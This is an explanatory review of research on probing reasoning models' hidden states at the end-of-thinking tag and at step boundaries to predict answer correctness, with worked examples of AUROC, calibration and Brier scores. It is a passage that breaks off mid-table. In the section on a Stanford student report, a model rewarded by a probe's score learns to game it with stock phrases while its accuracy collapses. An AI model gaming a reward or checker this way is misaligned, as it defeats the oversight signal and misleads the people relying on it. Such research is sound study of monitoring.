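# Reading a reasoning model's correctness and confidence at the end of its thinking

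## The end-of-thinking tag, hidden states, and how a probe is judged

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called the *reasoning trace*, before it answers the user. Language models read and write text in units called tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. One special token opens the reasoning trace, and another, the *end-of-thinking tag*, closes it.

Reasoning traces often run to thousands of tokens, and many end in a wrong answer. Since 2025 researchers have been training small classifiers, known as probes, on the numbers a model computes internally at the end-of-thinking tag and at the ends of earlier reasoning steps. The probes predict whether the answer is right and whether the thinking could already stop. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drew attention to the question. Such probes could help produce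 more trustworthy answers with less computation. A harder, theoretical question is whether a probe's ability to predict correctness at the tag means that the model has gathered its reasoning there, or only that the tag is a convenient place to look.

### What the model writes

Suppose a model is asked how many minutes a train journey takes if the train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:15. The model emits the start-of-thinking tag and writes a trace in three steps, with a blank line after each. The first step is "From 9:40 to 11:40 is 120 minutes. Take off 15 and that leaves 105." The second is "Wait, 11:15 is 25 minutes before 11:40, not 15. So 120 minus 25 is 95." The third is "The answer is 95." The model then emits the end-of-thinking tag and writes its answer, "The journey takes 95 minutes."

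Reasoning models learn this format in training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek built R1-Zero, the forerunner of its R1 model. DeepSeek used a prompt template that told the model to reason inside the tags and answer after them, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and following the format, with equal weight. Neither reward concerns what the model computes at the closing tag, so if a summary of the reasoning forms there, it does so either because it helped the model get answers right or by accident.

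Step three of the example matters because a probe that reads the tag may be reading a position a few tokens after the model wrote its answer in plain text. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) went through R1's traces by hand and divided them into stages: a restatement of the problem, a long first attempt that ends in an interim answer, reconsiderations, and a "final decision" that mostly restates confidence and gives the answer. One trace printed in full, about bolts of fibre for a robe, ends with a "Final Answer" heading and the number 3 directly before the tag. After the tag, the model works through the sum again for the user. *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (Koh, Choi and colleagues, 2026) also notes that complete traces often put a boxed answer immediately before the tag.

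### Hidden states, and two routes to the answer

A transformer, the architecture behind these models, turns each token into a vector and then updates that vector through a stack of layers. The vector at one token position after one layer is a *hidden state*. In outline, following Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the state at position i after layer l is

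h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + A(i, l) + F(i, l)

F is a small network that works on position i alone. A is attention, the only part that brings in information from other positions. Each attention head takes the previous layer's states h(j, l−1) at every position j up to and including i, weights them by numbers that sum to one, transforms them, and adds the result to the state at i. It does not use positions after i, because the model generates tokens from left to right and later ones do not exist yet.

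At the end-of-thinking tag, the model can attend to the question and every token of the trace. Over dozens of layers, the hidden state there could accumulate information such as the answer, how often the model backtracked, and how hard the question was, so the tag looks like a natural place for a probe.

But the answer tokens can also attend to the trace. When the model writes "95" after the tag, it can attend to the tag or directly to "So 120 minus 25 is 95". *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) formally describes hidden states as the only channel between layers and positions, so information from the trace has to travel through some of them, but the architecture doesn't require it to travel through the tag's. The tag's state could hold a perfect record of the trace even if the model doesn't use it and copies the answer from the text instead.

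The equation also implies that no later position reads a state from the final layer, because attention in layer l reads states from layer l−1. The model uses the final-layer state once, to choose the next token, and right after the tag that token is often only a line break. A probe on the last layer at the tag therefore reads a vector that can affect the answer only through that one choice. The same information may well be in lower layers too, where later positions can read it, but a last-layer probe cannot show whether it is.

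### Where researchers read

The simplest place to read is the *natural tag*, the end-of-thinking tag that the model generates itself. It exists only if the model ends its thinking. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes small thinking models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families that, on a fair number of prompts, kept reasoning until they filled the context window and never wrote the tag; the evaluators imposed a cap of 32,000 tokens. A set of natural tags therefore leaves out these unfinished traces, and the questions that led to them are probably not a random sample.

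An *inserted tag* is one that an experimenter adds to cut thinking short. The evaluation *S1Arena-MM* (2026) cuts one trace after 0, 128, 256 and so on up to 2,048 tokens, appends the tag each time and reads the model's answer probabilities directly after it. Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, add a tag after every line of the trace. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, force the tag as the first token, so that the model answers with no trace. The inserted text can include more than the tag. The recipe in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) puts a sentence before the tag to the effect that time is short and the solution must come now, so the state at that tag is computed from this sentence as well as the reasoning. An inserted tag lets a researcher read the same kind of token at any depth of the trace. However, the model's state there may not resemble its state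 at a natural tag, because it was about to write something else.

A *step boundary* is the last token of a reasoning step, often a blank line or the end of a sentence. Reading the hidden state there doesn't require changing the text, but it does require a definition of a step. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1's line breaks do not consistently match separate thoughts.

### Probes and their labels

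A probe takes a hidden state h, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, and returns a probability p. The linear version is

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector w holds one weight per entry of h, b is a single number, and the sigmoid squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Geometrically the probe looks for one direction in the space of hidden states along which right and wrong cases separate. A small multilayer probe puts one more stage in between:

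p = sigmoid(v·ReLU(Wh + c) + b)

W is a matrix, c and v are vectors, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This version can detect combinations that no single direction captures. Training either version changes only the probe's weights and leaves the reasoning model as it is. It lowers the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p for correct cases and −log(1 − p) for incorrect ones.

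The labels come from questions with known answers. At the natural tag, the label is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 if not; in the train example it is 1. At a step boundary, the label can record either whether the *intermediate answer* is right or whether the *final* answer will be. An intermediate answer is an answer to the original question that the model states partway through, such as the 105 at the end of step one. A second language model can find these answers in the trace and check them. The hidden state at the end of step one gets a 0 under the first labeling and a 1 under the second, so two probes at the same position can measure different things.

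Researchers have long disagreed about how powerful a probe should be. A flexible probe may learn the task itself instead of finding something the model already worked out. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews a remedy from Hewitt and Liang, which is to train the same probe on randomised labels and count only how much better it does on the real ones. Belinkov adds that this suits properties of single words but that its extension to whole sentences is less clear, so it may not suit correctness, which is a property of an entire trace. Other researchers want the best-performing probe, whatever its size. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) reports that there is still no consensus, and its experiments use both linear and multilayer probes. Researchers also have to choose which layer to probe, and they either use the middle layers as a rule of thumb or try them all.

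### Scores for a probe

Accuracy is misleading when most answers are right. If a model solves 90% of its questions, a probe that always outputs "correct" is 90% accurate, even though it can't tell right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is therefore *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct case higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random scoring gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

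Suppose a probe scores ten traces, six of them correct. The table sorts them into bins by score.

| Score range | Correct traces | Incorrect traces | Average score | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of all traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.95, 0.91, 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.75, 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.30 | 0.35, 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

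Six correct and four incorrect traces make 24 pairs. The correct trace has the higher score in 18 of them, so the AUROC is 18/24, or 0.75.

*Calibration* is a separate property. Among cases with a score near 0.9, about 90% should turn out to be correct. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how far the scores are from this. It is the average gap between each bin's average score and its share of correct answers, weighted by the number of traces in the bin. The last column adds up to 0.08, so the scores are off by eight percentage points on average. ECE depends on the choice of bins and is only a rough measure on small test sets. For the same ten scores, a single bin gives 0.06 and a separate bin for each trace gives 0.37.

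The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the average of (p − y)², where y is 1 for a correct trace and 0 for an incorrect one. It needs no bins, and lower is better. The ten traces give 0.21. Answering with the base rate of 0.6 every time would give 0.24, so this probe does only slightly better.

Another probe might score the same ten traces and give every correct one 0.98 and every incorrect one 0.92. It ranks them perfectly, so its AUROC is 1. But its average score is 0.956 and only 60% of the traces are correct, so with the bins above its ECE is about 0.36, and its Brier score of 0.34 is worse than that of the constant guess. Anyone who read 0.92 as "very probably right" would be wrong about all four traces with that score. The constant guess of 0.6 has an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it can't separate correct traces from incorrect ones.

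Poor calibration can often be fixed. A researcher can fit a curve on held-out data that maps 0.92 to a low probability and 0.98 to a high one. The curve preserves the order of the scores, so the AUROC doesn't change. Training can also cause poor calibration, because researchers often give the rarer class extra weight in the loss. This moves the probabilities away from the true frequencies but has little effect on the ranking.

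### Three senses of "summary"

The statement that the tag summarizes the reasoning can mean at least three things, and they call for different experiments.

Saying that a hidden state contains information about correctness or confidence can mean that the information is *decodable*, so a probe can read it from the state at the end-of-thinking tag. Testing this requires held-out traces and, preferably, a comparison with a predictor that sees only the text. The comparison matters because the preceding tokens already determine everything in the hidden state, a point that Sion (2026) makes about language models in general in *Before the Choice*. Successful decoding shows that the probe can extract the information, but the information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by any later computation, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns. A failed probe is also only weak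 evidence that the information is absent, because another probe or another layer might have succeeded.

It can mean that the answer *uses* the tag. To test that, researchers can block attention from the answer to the tag, overwrite the tag's hidden states, or turn attention to the tag up or down, as Koh and colleagues do with inserted tags, and then see whether the output changes. Measuring how much the answer attends to the tag is weaker evidence, since it shows that information could pass from the tag to the answer but not what the model did with it. However, a crude intervention may break the model in ways unrelated to the reasoning, and an answer that stays the same without the tag may have taken something from the trace that it would normally have taken from the tag.

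It can also mean that the tag is *sufficient*, so that the model could produce the answer from that position alone. The test is to block access to the trace while the model answers, leaving only the tag available, or to transplant the tag's states into a run that has no trace. The transplant is a case of activation patching, which *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes as moving a state into another run and observing how the output changes. Even if the model succeeds, it may not rely on the tag in an ordinary run, where the whole trace is available. Cutting a trace short, inserting a tag and asking for the answer does not test sufficiency, because the model can still use everything it wrote before the cut. A correct answer shows that the partial trace was enough, but not how much the tag contributed.

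## Probes at the ends of reasoning steps

A model can write several intermediate answers before it finishes reasoning. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the hidden state just after each one carries information about whether that answer is right. If it does, a probe can read correctness at many positions before the end-of-thinking tag, so a good score at the tag is weaker evidence that anything special happens there.

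### Building the probe

The study covers six open models. Five are R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning smaller Llama and Qwen models on R1's traces. Alibaba's Qwen team trained the sixth, QwQ-32B, with reinforcement learning. The questions come from four datasets: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), AIME (a harder American competition for high-school students) and KnowLogic (multiple-choice logic puzzles).

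Zhang and colleagues split each trace into paragraphs at its blank lines and start a new chunk at every paragraph that contains "wait", "double-check", "alternatively", "make sure", "another way", "verify" or "to confirm". Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then extracts the answer that each chunk reaches, if any, and marks it right or wrong using the reference answer. A chunk with no answer joins the nearest chunk that has one.

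In the train example, "Wait" opens a second chunk, and "The answer is 95" stays in that chunk because it contains no keyword. The first chunk has answer 105 and label 0, and the second has answer 95 and label 1. The probe reads the final-layer hidden state at the last token of each chunk. In the second chunk, that token is right before the end-of-thinking tag, so the last reading in a trace comes from almost the same place as a reading at the tag.

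Under the merging rule, if the model writes an answer and then a paragraph of doubts that produces no new answer, the doubts can end up in the same chunk as the answer. The reading then comes after the doubts, so a probe could score well partly by detecting that the model has just expressed doubt in the text.

Most intermediate answers are correct, so the researchers weight the loss:

L = −(1/N) Σ [ w·α·y·log p + (1 − y)·log(1 − p) ]

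Here y is the label, p is the probe's output, w is the number of incorrect training chunks divided by the number of correct ones, and α is a setting to tune. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, 77% of the training chunks are correct, so w is about 0.3. The value selected by the search was α = 2, which makes a correct chunk count 0.6 times as much as an incorrect one. With α = 1 the two classes would have equal total weight, and with α near 3.3 the loss would be unweighted. For GSM8K and MATH the selected value was 2 or 3 for all 12 probes, so the reweighting was mostly mild. This may partly explain why the scores were fairly well calibrated.

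The search also covered the size of the probe. Zhang and colleagues kept the smallest probe among the ten settings with the best validation accuracy, and in 15 of 24 cases it was linear. Because this rule favors small probes, the linear probe was close to the best in those cases but not necessarily the best. Training these probes requires reference answers, but a later step-level probe in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Multi-Step Reasoning by Probing Internal States* learns from labels that a larger model, or the same model, supplies.

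### How good the scores are

For R1-Distill-Llama-8B the AUROC is 0.84 on MATH, 0.82 on GSM8K, about 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on KnowLogic. Larger models generally gave better probes, and the one for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B exceeded 0.9 on AIME. Zhang and colleagues summarize these results as AUROC above 0.7 and ECE below 0.1. The KnowLogic figure already breaks the first half of that, and their own ECE values break the second:

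| Model | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Three of the 24 values are above 0.10, and three more round to 0.10. The AIME values are the least reliable. For the distilled models, the AIME test set has only 25 to 30 problems, which yield 104 to 323 chunks. Chunks from the same problem are not independent, so the effective sample size is closer to the number of problems. The researchers also discarded traces longer than 30,000 tokens, which on AIME probably came from the hardest questions.

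A low ECE doesn't guarantee a useful probe either. The QwQ-32B probe for GSM8K has an ECE of 0.03, but it labels nearly every answer as correct, and its accuracy of 83% is about what one would get by always predicting "correct". The accuracy, precision and recall of the AIME probe for R1-Distill-Llama-8B together imply that only about 12% of the test answers are right. Always predicting "incorrect" would then be 88% accurate, compared with 85% for the probe. The probe's Brier score of 0.11 is no better than that of a constant guess of 12%, but it still ranks answers fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.80.

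The same split between ranking and calibration shows up when a probe moves to a new dataset. These are the AUROC values for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with ECE in brackets:

| Training data | Test: GSM8K | Test: MATH | Test: AIME | Test: KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

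Probes transfer between GSM8K and MATH with almost no loss in performance. On AIME they keep most of their ranking ability but become badly calibrated, as one would expect when a probe trained on a dataset with 77% correct answers is applied to one with 12%. Even the probe trained on the logic puzzles performs poorly on them. Oddly, it ranks AIME answers as well as the probe trained on AIME does, so at least some of what it learned isn't specific to logic puzzles.

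Results for other models are less consistent. For QwQ-32B, the MATH probe scores only 0.55 on GSM8K, barely above chance. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the GSM8K probe scores 0.98 on AIME, but on only 104 chunks. The appendix gives identical same-dataset scores for all five other models, apparently by mistake, so the gains and losses it lists relative to those scores are unreliable.

These results don't show how much of a probe's score comes from information already in the text. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.81 for a probe over the steps of a trace and 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier that uses only features of the text. Much of the probe's score may therefore be achievable from the text alone.

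### Before the answer appears

If the hidden state only registered a finished answer, a probe should fail earlier in the chunk. To test this, Zhang and colleagues took the state at the end of every paragraph in a chunk, labeled it by whether the chunk's upcoming answer was correct, and trained a new probe, again for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH. Accuracy peaks at 79% at the end of the chunk. It is 14 points lower a tenth of the way through, 10 points lower at the halfway mark and 5 points lower at 95%. Most of the improvement comes in the first and last tenths. ECE reaches its minimum of 0.03 about 60% of the way through, while the Brier score keeps improving to the end.

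The paper presents this as evidence that correctness is readable well before the model has written the answer. The accuracy figures of 65% and 69% are weak support, because they are no better than always guessing "correct". In the training data 77% of the chunks are correct, and the published scores imply roughly 70% in the test data. The early states may well contain some signal, since a weighted loss can push accuracy below the base rate even when the probe's ranking is informative, and AUROC does rise with accuracy toward the end of the chunk. But an early signal may not be specific to the answer in that chunk. By the middle of a trace the model has read the question and often written earlier answers, and both help predict whether the next one will be right. The jump in the last tenth of the chunk, where the model finishes the calculation and states the result, is clearer.

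### Stopping at a confident answer

Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to cut traces short at the first intermediate answer that scored above a threshold, and counted that answer as final. They tested this on MATH with one model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and a limit of 10,000 tokens per trace. Full traces give 88.6% accuracy. A threshold of 0.9 keeps that accuracy and saves 19% of the tokens. A threshold of 0.85 saves about 24%, but accuracy falls to 88.2%. The abstract describes the 24% saving as coming "without compromising performance", which is fair in practice, since the drop is two problems out of 500. At a threshold of 0.8, accuracy is 87.4%, compared with about 82.5% for a rule that stops after a fixed number of answers and uses a similar number of tokens.

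The researchers measured the savings on traces that the model had already finished. Gemini, with the reference answer in its prompt, had marked each intermediate answer, and the researchers used that answer instead of having the model write one. A system that stops a live model has to find the answers itself, and it can't tell that a chunk has ended until the model starts the next one. The two thresholds are also points on a curve that the researchers plotted using the test problems.

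Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode correctness but fail to use it. In a university news article about the work, co-author Chen Zhao said the models have a sense of when they are right, but "they don't use it on their own". The early-exit trial shows that a classifier with access to correct labels can stop sooner than the model does, which doesn't quite establish that the model fails to use the information. The model may use it for something else, such as deciding whether to try a new method or recheck the old one. DeepSeek also trained these distilled models to imitate R1's long traces, and a model that imitates rechecking will recheck even when it doesn't need to. A direct test would compare how often the model continues after high-scoring and low-scoring answers, which the study doesn't report.

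### Where correct and incorrect solutions separate

The sharp rise near the end of a chunk has a counterpart at the scale of a whole solution. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to number its steps ("Step 1:", "Step 2:") and put a fixed marker before the final answer. They recorded the hidden state at the token before each marker and measured how far it moved from one marker to the next. The model is an ordinary chat model with no end-of-thinking tag, but the answer marker plays a similar role by separating the working from the answer.

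On GSM8K, correct and incorrect solutions differ little in their early steps and more near the end. Between the first two step markers, the final-layer state moves 170.1 units on average in correct solutions and 169.8 in incorrect ones. Between the last step and the answer marker, it moves 115.0 units in correct solutions and 101.6 in incorrect ones. Classifiers using features from the first steps predict the final answer's correctness with an AUROC of about 0.63, while those using features from the end reach 0.87 at the best layer in one run and average 0.85 over three runs.

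A low early score is unsurprising, because in many wrong solutions the model hasn't made the mistake yet. At that point, the probe may be picking up little more than the difficulty of the question. Length doesn't explain the late score, since the number of steps alone gives 0.65 and the late score hardly changes when correct and incorrect solutions are matched for length. Features of the model's next-token predictions, such as their entropy, reach 0.77.

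Adding the path the states take doesn't measurably improve a probe that reads the state before the answer marker. In an appendix by Sun and colleagues, that state alone scores 0.859 after compression to 128 dimensions, and the features that add the last step's movement score 0.853. This result weakens their argument that correctness shows in the path as well as in where the states end up. The final position may be enough simply because the finished calculation comes right before it.

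The signal also depends heavily on the setting. The GSM8K predictor drops to 0.73 on MATH problems, 0.64 on the general-knowledge test MMLU and 0.60 on GSM8K itself when the model may format its solution freely. The last drop is the clearest evidence of this, because the questions are the same and only the prompt and layout have changed. Probes that identify the step number still reach a best-layer accuracy of at least 0.83 in free-form text. So the states carry a fairly general record of progress through the solution, but the correctness predictor seems to have learned features of one format.

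Sun and colleagues also tried to use the predictions to improve accuracy. Adding "Wait, let me double check." before every answer lowered accuracy by 30.5 points, because the model abandoned many correct solutions. Adding it only to the 12% of cases that the predictor flagged reduced the loss to 0.7 points. The best prompt for the flagged cases, another "Step" marker, raised accuracy by 0.9 points. It corrected 26 of the 90 wrong solutions in those cases but spoiled 14 correct ones. In another experiment, the researchers nudged the states back toward the average path of correct solutions whenever they strayed too far. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on six-step problems but barely changed on problems with five steps or fewer.

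### "Wait", "Hmm" and peaks of information

The chunk and step studies both choose their reading positions in advance. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, instead measured every token, to see where the hidden state is most closely related to the correct answer. Mutual information is the natural quantity for this. It is zero when two variables are independent and grows as one reveals more about the other, but it is very hard to estimate for vectors with thousands of entries. The researchers substitute the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC):

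HSIC = tr(K H L H) / (n − 1)²

K holds the similarities between pairs of hidden states, L holds those between the corresponding representations of the reference answer, H is a matrix that subtracts averages, and n is the number of samples. The value is high when similar hidden states correspond to similar reference answers. A token counts as a peak if its value exceeds Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1), where Q1 and Q3 are the first and third quartiles of all the values in the trace.

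On 100 MATH problems and six reasoning models, peaks make up between 0.5% and 4.8% of tokens. Qian and colleagues convert the hidden states at the peaks into the tokens those states predict. The most common include "So", "Hmm", "Wait", "Let" and "Okay", which they call thinking tokens.

The lower end of that range is unimpressive because the peak rule, a standard test for outliers, would flag about 0.35% of points in normally distributed random noise. The traces in the study average only 490 to 512 tokens, which suggests a cap at 512, whereas full reasoning traces often run to thousands. The peaks therefore come mostly from the opening of the reasoning and can't show whether information builds up toward the end-of-thinking tag.

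Qian and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for why peaks should matter. If y is the correct answer and h₁ to h_T are the hidden states, the probability of error satisfies

p(error) ≤ ½ [ H(y) − Σ I(y; h_j | h_1, …, h_{j−1}) ]

H(y) is the initial uncertainty about the answer, and each term in the sum is the information that one state adds to all the earlier ones. The measured peaks instead compare each state with the answer separately, without accounting for earlier states. A state at a peak could therefore repeat information that earlier states already contained, which would leave the bound unchanged.

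The peaks matter for interpreting the probes because the state that predicts "Wait" sits one position before the word, often at the blank line that ends the previous step. Zhang and colleagues take their readings close to this position, and they use the final layer, whose only role there is to choose the next token. Their probe may therefore be partly detecting whether the model is about to question its answer. That would still be a real signal of correctness, but a much more ordinary one than an internal judgment of whether the mathematics is right.

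To test whether the words matter, Qian and colleagues set the probability of thinking tokens to zero during generation. Accuracy on math benchmarks dropped markedly, while blocking the same number of randomly chosen other tokens had little effect. The comparison is uneven because the thinking tokens include words such as "So", "Let", "If" and "To", which mathematical prose uses constantly, whereas a random token from the vocabulary is usually one the model would rarely write. A fair control would block equally common words. Qian and colleagues also report in the appendix that the decline isn't steady and that a model that can't write "Wait" sometimes writes "But wait" instead.

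Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They blocked a narrower list of words that signal hesitation or a change of direction, such as "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and "however", in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Responses became about 31% shorter. Accuracy rose on two of six math benchmarks and fell on the other four, and the unweighted average went from 41.5% to 40.9%. In this model, the words used many tokens and contributed little to accuracy, but removing them did not improve the answers overall.

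Even this depends on the 8,192-token limit that Ding and colleagues set. The unmodified model often reached that limit, and blocking the words reduced the share of failures that they attribute to excessive reflection and cut-off responses from 86% to 37%. With a larger limit, the model might have finished more of those traces, and leaving the words in might have given better results than blocking them. The two studies are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest, because they block different words in mostly different models.

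Ding and colleagues also found that incorrect responses contain twice as many of these words as correct ones, and that inserting a single "wait" makes another "wait" about a hundred times more likely over the next 20 positions. A probe on the hidden state could therefore predict failure by detecting that the model keeps producing hesitation words, and a simple word count could do the same. The two blocking experiments don't intervene directly on the hidden states, so they don't show that the model needed the information at a peak.

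### What training contributes

Zhang and colleagues suspected that the correctness signal comes from training on long reasoning traces. They compared R1-Distill-Llama-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, and the Instruct model's probe ranked answers less well and was worse calibrated, even when both probes predicted the correctness of final answers only. But the two setups differ in several ways. The Instruct model writes its own short solutions, so the probe reads it after different text. It gives one reading per problem, compared with about six for the reasoning model, so its probe has far fewer training examples. The two models also went through different fine-tuning and solve different questions. Passing identical traces through both models and probing the same tokens would remove most of these differences.

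The results of Sun and colleagues make the strong form of the suspicion less likely. They got an AUROC of about 0.85 from the same Instruct model on the easier GSM8K, so a readable signal doesn't require long reasoning traces. They also compared the untuned base Llama, the Instruct version and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and found that probes for the step number transfer between nearly all pairs of models with accuracy above 0.90. The main change in the reasoning model is that probes can already distinguish the state before the answer marker at the first layer, with accuracy above 0.99, compared with 0.93 in the base model and 0.80 in the Instruct model. A single layer can't do much reasoning, so this separation probably comes from nearby wording, and it concerns where the solution ends rather than whether it is correct.

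Reinforcement learning is another candidate, because it rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones, while fine-tuning on good traces shows a model mostly successes. *CLUE* (2025) uses this to explain why correct and incorrect traces form more distinct clusters in two models trained with reinforcement learning than in two trained by imitation. The four models also differ in size and origin, so the explanation is only a hypothesis. It also seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' results, where the imitation-trained models give good probes and QwQ-32B doesn't stand out. The two findings are compatible if imitation leaves a direction that a trained probe can find but that simple clustering misses.

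*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project report for a Stanford course, gives a better comparison because it follows one model through training. The students used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers into an equation that equals a target. They started from a version that had learned from example solutions and trained it for 100 steps with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct equations. On 406 new problems, the AUROC of a linear probe at the end-of-thinking tag rose from 0.904 to 0.980. At random positions within the trace, it stayed at 0.562. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 0.974 at the end-of-thinking tag after the same kind of training.

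In this case the signal was already strong, and reinforcement learning made it stronger. It is unclear whether training changed the hidden states or only the text, because each probe reads traces from its own version of the model. If the trained model more often writes out a working equation just before the tag, that alone would make correctness easier to read. A probe from before reinforcement learning still scores 0.953 on the later model, which suggests that training mostly strengthened an existing signal. Correctness is also unusually easy to probe on Countdown, since a valid equation in the trace nearly determines whether the answer is correct.

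Yeung and Ramaswamy found that the states follow the current answer. The small model often gave several answers in a row after its thinking, and they applied a separate probe at the start of each one. In 490 responses that began with a correct answer and ended with a wrong one, the probe's average score fell from 0.86 to 0.15, close to the level for responses that were wrong throughout. The probe did not detect the earlier correct answer, although another probe might have.

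In their most useful experiment, the students trained the model with the probe's score as the reward. The model soon learned to get scores near 0.99, but its accuracy collapsed, in one run from 29% to 7% on the first answer. It raised its scores by filling its traces with phrases such as "let me" and "step by step", which were correlated with correct answers in the probe's training data. Some of the probe's near-perfect AUROC therefore came from style. The students also added the probe's direction to the original trained model's hidden state at the tag, which changed accuracy by between −7 and +2 points relative to adding a random direction. After training on the probe's score, the difference was +8 points at one strength and −5 at double that strength. They interpret the +8 as the direction becoming causal, but with only 97 traces per condition, chance alone could easily produce a gap of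 that size.

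## Probes between the thinking and the answer

A probe that reads the model once, after the reasoning ends, avoids several problems of step-level probes. Researchers don't have to decide where each step ends, and the label is whether the final answer is right. Yeung and Ramaswamy got their best readings at the end-of-thinking tag, but this was on a number puzzle where the trace nearly reveals the result.

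*CLUE* uses the same position without training a classifier. For each trace, the method takes the hidden states of all layers at the end-of-thinking tag and subtracts the states at the start-of-thinking tag:

Δh = h(end tag) − h(start tag)

It averages these differences separately for past traces that led to right answers and those that led to wrong ones. It classifies a new trace as correct if its difference is closer to the right-answer average, using Euclidean distance computed at each layer and then averaged. The start-of-thinking tag comes before any reasoning, so its state is the same for every trace of a given question. Subtracting it removes some of what the model had already computed from the question. It can't remove all of the question's influence, because a hard question also affects the closing state in other ways, such as by making the trace longer.

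### The last token before the answer

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, put their probe slightly later, at the last token before the answer. They compared it with verbalized confidence, the number a model gives when asked how sure it is. They tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, on four sets of factual questions: TriviaQA (quiz questions), EntityQuestions (simple facts about particular people, places and things), NQ-open (questions people typed into Google) and SimpleQA-Verified (deliberately difficult facts). Each model answered 1,000 questions from each set, ten times each.

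The prompt asks the model to reason, then write a "FINAL ANSWER" marker, a line break, the answer and a confidence score from 1 to 100. The probe reads the model's state at that line break. By then, Qwen3-14B has closed its reasoning with the end-of-thinking tag. Ministral-3-8B usually writes the marker, answer and score inside its reasoning trace and then repeats them outside it. Xi and colleagues use the last marker in the response, so in Ministral the probe often reads the state after the model has already written its answer and stated confidence. Qwen writes these in its trace less often, but about 23% of its responses mention a confidence number there.

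The researchers picked this token from seven candidates, including the first token after the thinking and several positions within the answer and the score. Only this token worked reliably across models, datasets and sampling temperatures. The end-of-thinking tag was not a candidate, so the comparison doesn't show whether it would have worked as well.

The probe is a logistic regression with a penalty that keeps its weights small. Xi and colleagues trained it on roughly 10,000 responses to TriviaQA questions and used only TriviaQA data to choose the layer. For Qwen they chose the hidden state after layer 24 of 40. For Ministral they chose the output of the small network (F in the earlier equation) in layer 20 of 34. They report that the best layers are roughly 60 to 65% of the way through the model, and that a broad range of neighboring layers works about equally well. The model can read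 these states from later positions, but it can't read the final-layer states that Zhang and colleagues probed at intermediate answers. Probes near the output layers did worse on the three other datasets. A small multilayer probe did no better overall than the linear one.

### Probe scores and stated scores

| Model | Questions | Share correct | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe | Brier, stated | Brier, probe |
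|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | TriviaQA | 0.729 | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.825 | 0.948 | 0.184 | 0.081 |
| Qwen3-14B | EntityQuestions | 0.267 | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.812 | 0.913 | 0.455 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3-14B | NQ-open | 0.440 | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.705 | 0.826 | 0.416 | 0.177 |
| Qwen3-14B | SimpleQA | 0.066 | 0.661 | 0.075 | 0.627 | 0.705 | 0.532 | 0.076 |
| Ministral-3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.664 | 0.247 | 0.023 | 0.669 | 0.919 | 0.263 | 0.105 |
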